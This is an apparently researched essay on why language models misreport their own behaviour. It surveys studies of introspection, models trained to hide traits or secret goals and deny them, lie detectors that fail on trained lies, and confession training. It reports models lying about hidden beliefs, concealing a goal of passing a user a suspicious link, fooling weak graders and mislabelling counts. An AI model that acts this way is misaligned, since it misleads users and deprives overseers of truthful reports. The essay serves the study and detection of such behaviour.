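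Other experiments kept expectations roughly constant and changed how much the result mattered. People were more self-serving about a test when researchers called it well established than when they called it new and unproven. In an experiment by Gollwitzer, Earle and Stephan, participants took an intelligence test, rode an exercise bike and then learned whether they had done well on the test. Those who got their results five minutes after the ride were still physically aroused but no longer connected this with the exercise, and they showed a strong self-serving bias. Those who got them after one minute or nine minutes showed little. A few minutes' delay shouldn't change how well people expected to do, so the difference is fairly good evidence that emotion played a part.

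Anderson and Slusher tried to combine the two explanations. In their experiments, making a task more important to people's self-image changed which beliefs about themselves seemed relevant to it. Those beliefs then produced the usual self-serving pattern even in observers who had no personal stake. On this account, motivation affects how people set up the question, and they then answer it by ordinary reasoning. Kunda similarly argued that people search their memories to support the conclusion they want, and can believe it only if they find enough support. Kruglanski contrasted Kunda's view that the debate had been won with Tetlock and Levi's argument that it could never be won.

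Shepperd and colleagues call the choice between motivation and reasoning a false dichotomy, but they think one double standard does reveal a motive. People tend to ask whether they *can* believe good news and whether they *must* believe bad news, and Shepperd and colleagues can think of no explanation for this except motivation.

In signal detection terms, a double standard is a lower criterion for accepting good news. Expectations can also lower a criterion, so the evidence for a double standard is stronger when people have no reason to expect one answer. Molden and Higgins describe an experiment in which everyone tested positive for an imaginary enzyme. People who believed the enzyme was good for their health trusted the test however unreliable it was supposed to be, while those who believed it was harmful largely dismissed a test with a 10% false-positive rate. Nobody could have had expectations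 about the enzyme itself, but people who felt well might still have been more surprised by bad news about their health.

The most informative experiments in this dispute changed people's expectations or their stake in the result. Counting more self-serving answers under the original conditions would not have helped resolve the dispute.

### What each comparison leaves open

| Comparison | What it separates | What could still explain the result |
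|---|---|---|
| Average error | Reports that lean one way from reports that don't | A mistaken default, or a default that desirability has shifted |
| Slope of error on truth | Reports that follow the truth from a fixed answer | If they follow it, a default that varies with the question; if they don't, denial by a system that knows the truth |
| Harmful, creditable and neutral behaviours | A favourable lean from a habit of giving low or high numbers | A default that describes AI assistants favourably throughout |
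| Generic-subject question | A general picture of AI systems from something specific to answers about "me" | A separate default for "me", or better information about itself |
| Systems better than the default | A fixed default from a known true value that desirability has shifted | An uninformed guess that desirability has shifted |
| Reports on both finished and unfinished tasks | Poor sensitivity from a lean towards "done" | An expectation of success, rewards that favoured "done", or misleading evidence |

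## What evidence beyond error counts can reveal the cause?

Researchers can learn more about why a model misreports itself by changing the model than by counting more of its errors. They have given models preferences that no default answer would describe, checked whether models have information they deny having, and trained models to admit faults. They have also compared the parts of a model that make a decision with the parts that report it. These experiments show that models can report some facts about themselves that they couldn't have guessed, and that some false denials disappear after honesty training. But most of the models had special training, so the results are weaker evidence of why ordinary models understate their failings.

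### Preferences that a model couldn't guess

A default answer can match the truth just because the truth is what one would expect. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, prevented this by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom chose between options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. The condos differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. Macbeth always picked the condo with the higher weighted total. Because the weights were random, he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

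The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The models then made new choices for the same characters, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights each model was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. Because the conversations were separate, the models couldn't work out the answer by looking back at their choices.

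| Correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, which never learned the preferences | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

Because the weights were random, the default μ in the equation for self-reports could not follow the truth. Desirability should also matter little, since a taste for small condos sounds no worse than a taste for large ones. The correlations of .54 and .50 are therefore good evidence that λ, the degree of access, was above zero for these preferences. If the trained models had done no better than the original ones, the obvious explanation would have been a lack of access.

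Researchers could use the same design to test for motivated misreporting by training models to show harmful and neutral behaviours at random rates. If a model reported the neutral rates accurately but understated the harmful ones, a desirability shift would be the most likely cause, because the model would have shown that it can report rates learned in this way. If it reported both badly, a lack of access to its own rates would be a more likely cause.

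Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices could also have taught their models to give matching descriptions without looking inward, as if they had stored the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. Singh and colleagues draw the same distinction between stored self-knowledge and monitoring a decision as it happens. Either would count as introspective access, because general knowledge of AI systems couldn't supply the answer. But if later training changed the choices, a model relying on a stored description might go on describing the old preferences.

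Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. When the models chose for 100 new characters, the correlation between their reports and their choices rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The starting correlations are weak evidence that the models had access to their own preferences, since common sense could guide both the choices and the reports. The improvement is more informative, although the models may partly have learned how to express a preference on the scale.

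### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

An older test compares a model with an outsider that has learned from the same records. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of replies they hadn't yet written, such as the second character or whether they would choose the option that made more money. The models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it scored 49.4% on new sets of questions.

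The researchers then trained one model on another's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own replies about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, though GPT-4o was generally more capable and had learned from the same number of examples. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match, which is hard to explain if the model was relying on a stored description of its behaviour. But the method failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

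Binder and colleagues suggested that a model might predict a feature of its own reply by self-simulation, meaning that it internally works out the reply and then reads off the feature. Singh and colleagues accept that this would involve privileged access, but not that the model would be representing its own internal states. Self-simulation also has a practical limit for self-reports about dispositions, because a model might be able to work out its next word this way but not how often it would give in over thousands of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar asked models for rates of this kind, so their finding of almost no self-knowledge doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' result.

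Similarity could also explain why models predict themselves better than they predict other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses work by Song and others, who found that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them. A model resembles itself most, and they found no additional benefit from being the same model. The paper concludes that models do have an advantage in predicting themselves, because the predictor and its target have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of how they process information.

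Newer tests disagree about whether models have an advantage over outside models in describing their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how their own answers would change, and also trained each to judge the same kind of claims about the other. Training helped a great deal, but models trained to judge each other did just as well as models trained to judge themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) did find an advantage, using written explanations. Models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict their behaviour better than outside models' explanations did, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of the models could draw on their written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. The outside models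 came from different model families, though, so similarity may still account for part of the advantage.

If a model answers neutral questions about itself no more accurately than an equally informed outsider, it probably has no specific information to report. On an embarrassing question, a model that was hiding the truth would also do badly. If a model outperformed outsiders on neutral questions but lost that advantage when the accurate answer was discreditable, that would suggest motivated misreporting. None of these experiments made that comparison.

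### Does the model hold the information it denies?

Cooney and colleagues call a false denial a lie only if there is evidence that the model believes the opposite when it makes the denial. They surveyed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found little such evidence. Many of the models might just have learned which reply goes with which question.

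Cooney and colleagues therefore took more care with their own 13 models, whose hidden traits included the maths underperformance and the belief about the user's gender described earlier. They removed training examples in which the written reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. They then checked whether the belief affected the models' answers when no one asked about it. In one test, a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery and being pleased with the trip, which in French shows the speaker's gender. The model that denied knowing its user was female still used the feminine forms.

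Across many tasks like this, the gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. Even a fully consistent model wouldn't reach 100%, because some tasks have acceptable answers that don't depend on gender.

If information shapes a model's other answers but is missing from its direct answer, that points to motivated misreporting, in this case because the training examples taught the model to deny what it believed. If the information never affects anything the model does, it is more likely that the model lacks access to it, though the researchers may have chosen the wrong tasks. The method is also circular in one way, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they can already detect.

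They used these models to evaluate four lie detectors. For comparison, they prompted 31 ordinary models to lie about trivia questions that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The next table covers the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50. The medians are for the trained models and the Qwen models they were built on.

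| Detector | Lies the model was prompted to tell | Lies the model was trained to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal activity during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on internal activity when answering "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read both the reasoning and the reply, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The "did you lie?" probe worked well (0.85) when the researchers prompted a model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to, so training probably caused that probe's decline. The other two detectors performed poorly even on the prompted version.

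Two of the detectors were therefore almost useless on lies that training had instilled, the kind that matters most for flattering self-reports. If such a detector doesn't flag a model's denial of a failing, that is hardly evidence that the denial is sincere. Small technical choices also affect detection rates. When Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which a probe had caught at least 96% of lies, the probe caught 73.2% after they corrected how the study set its threshold.

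### What happens when a model learns to admit faults?

Rewarding honesty should make a model's reports more accurate only if the model has the information. Otherwise, it may admit to faults more often without getting better at telling when it is at fault. So researchers need to count false admissions as well as missed ones. Invented figures show the difference:

| | Admits a fault when at fault | Admits a fault when not at fault |
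|---|---|---|
| Before honesty training | 10% | 5% |
| After training that changes the default to "I made a mistake" | 70% | 65% |
| After training that makes reports follow the information | 90% | 5% |

Anyone who tested only runs with a fault would see the middle row as a great success. Llama-3.3-70B's false confessions show that this risk is real. The bottom row rules out a simple change of default, but the model may have been withholding information, or training may have taught it to use information it had previously ignored.

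Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, obtained a result like the one in the bottom row. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. Half of the first answers were wrong. They then gave the model four long tasks that came with a secret goal. In one, it had to tutor a user while getting them to receive a suspicious link, and it was instructed to keep this confidential.

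When the researchers asked afterwards about hidden goals, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having one. The trained version nearly always did. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false admissions and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.98, and it falsely admitted to a hidden goal in at most 1% of the runs without one. These figures imply that it missed roughly 3% to 4% of the hidden goals. In a longer interrogation, the trained version revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

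The model certainly had the information, because its instructions stated the secret goal. Its original denials were therefore misreports made under orders, and the training overcame those orders. The experiment didn't test whether a model knows its own tendencies. The trained model described the goal whether or not it had achieved it. It could also uncover goals in records of tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, though less reliably, so an outsider could get much of the information from the records.

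A further experiment suggests that the training worked mainly by making the model's reports match more closely what it took to be true, and not just by teaching it to say "my answer was false". Li and colleagues found difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version to judge its answers by the official solution, and another to judge them by what it apparently believed, so that it called its usual wrong answer true. Both versions learned to call some answers false, but the one that followed its own beliefs kept much of the improvement in admitting secret goals, while the other lost most of it.

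Even after honesty training, the model was less likely to admit that its behaviour could cause harm than that it had a hidden goal, partly because some goals, such as booking overpriced flights, weren't clearly harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training had made the model less likely to call itself harmful, which would mean that a desirability shift survived the honesty training. The model also became less obedient. When a user's instructions conflicted with its developer's, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%, so some confessions may reflect weaker obedience to the secrecy order.

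OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a change to the reward used to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After its main answer, the model could write a separate confession listing what the instructions required and whether the answer met each requirement. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the main answer's score, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault.

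In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. The wording suggests that this is a share of all runs. If so, the model failed to confess in a larger share of the runs where it broke its instructions. For example, if it broke them in 40% of runs, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those. The text of the announcement gives no rate for false confessions, so we can't tell from it how much of the result comes from a greater readiness to confess.

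OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Missing information would produce this pattern, since errors that remain when honesty carries no penalty are unlikely to come from a wish to avoid one. But this is OpenAI's own reading of its model's errors, and confusion can be hard to tell from concealment.

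In another experiment, OpenAI trained both the main answers and the confessions with a weak grader that the model could fool. The main answers scored higher with this grader, but a stronger grader found them less accurate. The confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted almost every failure. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to write than a coherent false one. If so, honest reports can outscore false ones even with a weak grader, as long as it scores the reports separately from the work.

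One of OpenAI's examples shows why a confession doesn't prove that the model had been hiding something. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate, but it then labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" as if it had counted them. In its confession, it wrote that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words. So it had reason to doubt the labels when it wrote them, but it may have found the specific error only when it checked its answer for the confession, just as Greenblatt's agents may have found unfinished work only when he asked about it.

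### Comparing the decision with the report

Researchers can also look inside the model for a link between a behaviour and the model's report of it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the random-preference experiment with Qwen3 models, whose internal workings they could inspect and alter. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model only on choices. In an early saved version, the model's choices followed the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices only weakly (0.25). In a later version, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

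The early version shows that a model can have information and still be unable to report it. It used the preferences whenever it made a choice, and it had no apparent reason to hide them. Evidence that information affects a model's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the model is withholding it, because the information also has to be available to the part that produces the report.

Where the model stores the information seems to matter. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the later version depended on preference information five or six layers earlier than the early version did. The researchers then trained a smaller, 40-layer model. It reported its preferences poorly when training could change every layer, and much better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but not when training could change only later ones. The researchers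 suspect that the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can only use information that arrives early enough.

Their main test doesn't require anyone to read the reports. They trained small add-ons for the two versions of the larger model, with each add-on covering one new character, and selected 32 matched pairs. Every add-on built on the later version produced accurate reports, and every one built on the early version produced inaccurate reports. The researchers estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with a score of 1 meaning identical. The average score was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.16 to 0.36).

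The inaccurate reporters relied most on layer 49 for choosing and layer 38 for reporting, while the accurate ones relied most on layer 38 for both. To check that this overlap mattered, the researchers switched on only the parts most important for one task and gave the model the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

If a wrong report shares little computation with the behaviour it describes, this suggests that the model lacked access to the relevant information. The overlap should be large if the model retrieved the correct information and then altered it. Atkinson and colleagues didn't test a model that had learned to deny its preferences, so nobody knows whether their measure would detect this. They regard high similarity between the two computations as good evidence that a report is accurate, but a model that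 used the information to deny its preferences might also score highly.

The measure also can't yet diagnose an individual model. Scores for the two groups overlapped, and a low score was only weak evidence that a report was wrong. Across 100 characters within the early version, similarity correlated only weakly with report accuracy (0.197), and the confidence interval almost reached zero.

A model can also report an internal change correctly just by detecting that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added a pattern representing a particular concept to some models' internal activity, then asked whether anyone had tampered with the models' "thoughts". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B sometimes detected the change, and rarely reported tampering when there had been none. But they also reported tampering when an ordinary prompt told them to be obsessed with the concept, and they couldn't reliably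 distinguish the two situations. They seem to have detected that something was unusual without identifying what it was. That ability wouldn't help a model estimate how often it lies or gives in to users.

### Do these results apply to ordinary models?

Specially trained models show what can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary models. The specially trained models learned their random preferences from thousands of examples of simple choices between two options. An ordinary model picks up a habit such as giving in to users from much more varied training, which may not make the habit something the model can report. When Atkinson and colleagues trained all the layers of Qwen3 models in five sizes, only the largest came to report its preferences accurately. Two smaller models tended to report the opposite of what they chose, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

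For ordinary models, the most direct evidence is still Blandfort and Pawar's finding that a model's self-reports matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. They note that Anthropic found a kind of introspection on internal activity that was stronger in more capable models, but they saw no such trend when models described their behaviour across situations. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trained models to report internal signals, leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training.

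The evidence about deliberate denial has a similar limit. Cooney and colleagues made their lying models by imitating what a model does when a prompt tells it to lie, and they warn that lies that arise elsewhere in training may look different inside the model. Li and colleagues doubt that their results would extend to goals that a model acquired in training and can't put into words.

The honesty experiments probably carry over best to reports on completed work. The information is usually in the agent's log, just as the secret goal was in the instructions, and researchers can check the answer. If an agent trained on confessions began to admit that it hadn't opened some files, without also denying reviews it had completed, missing information would be unlikely to explain its earlier false claims.
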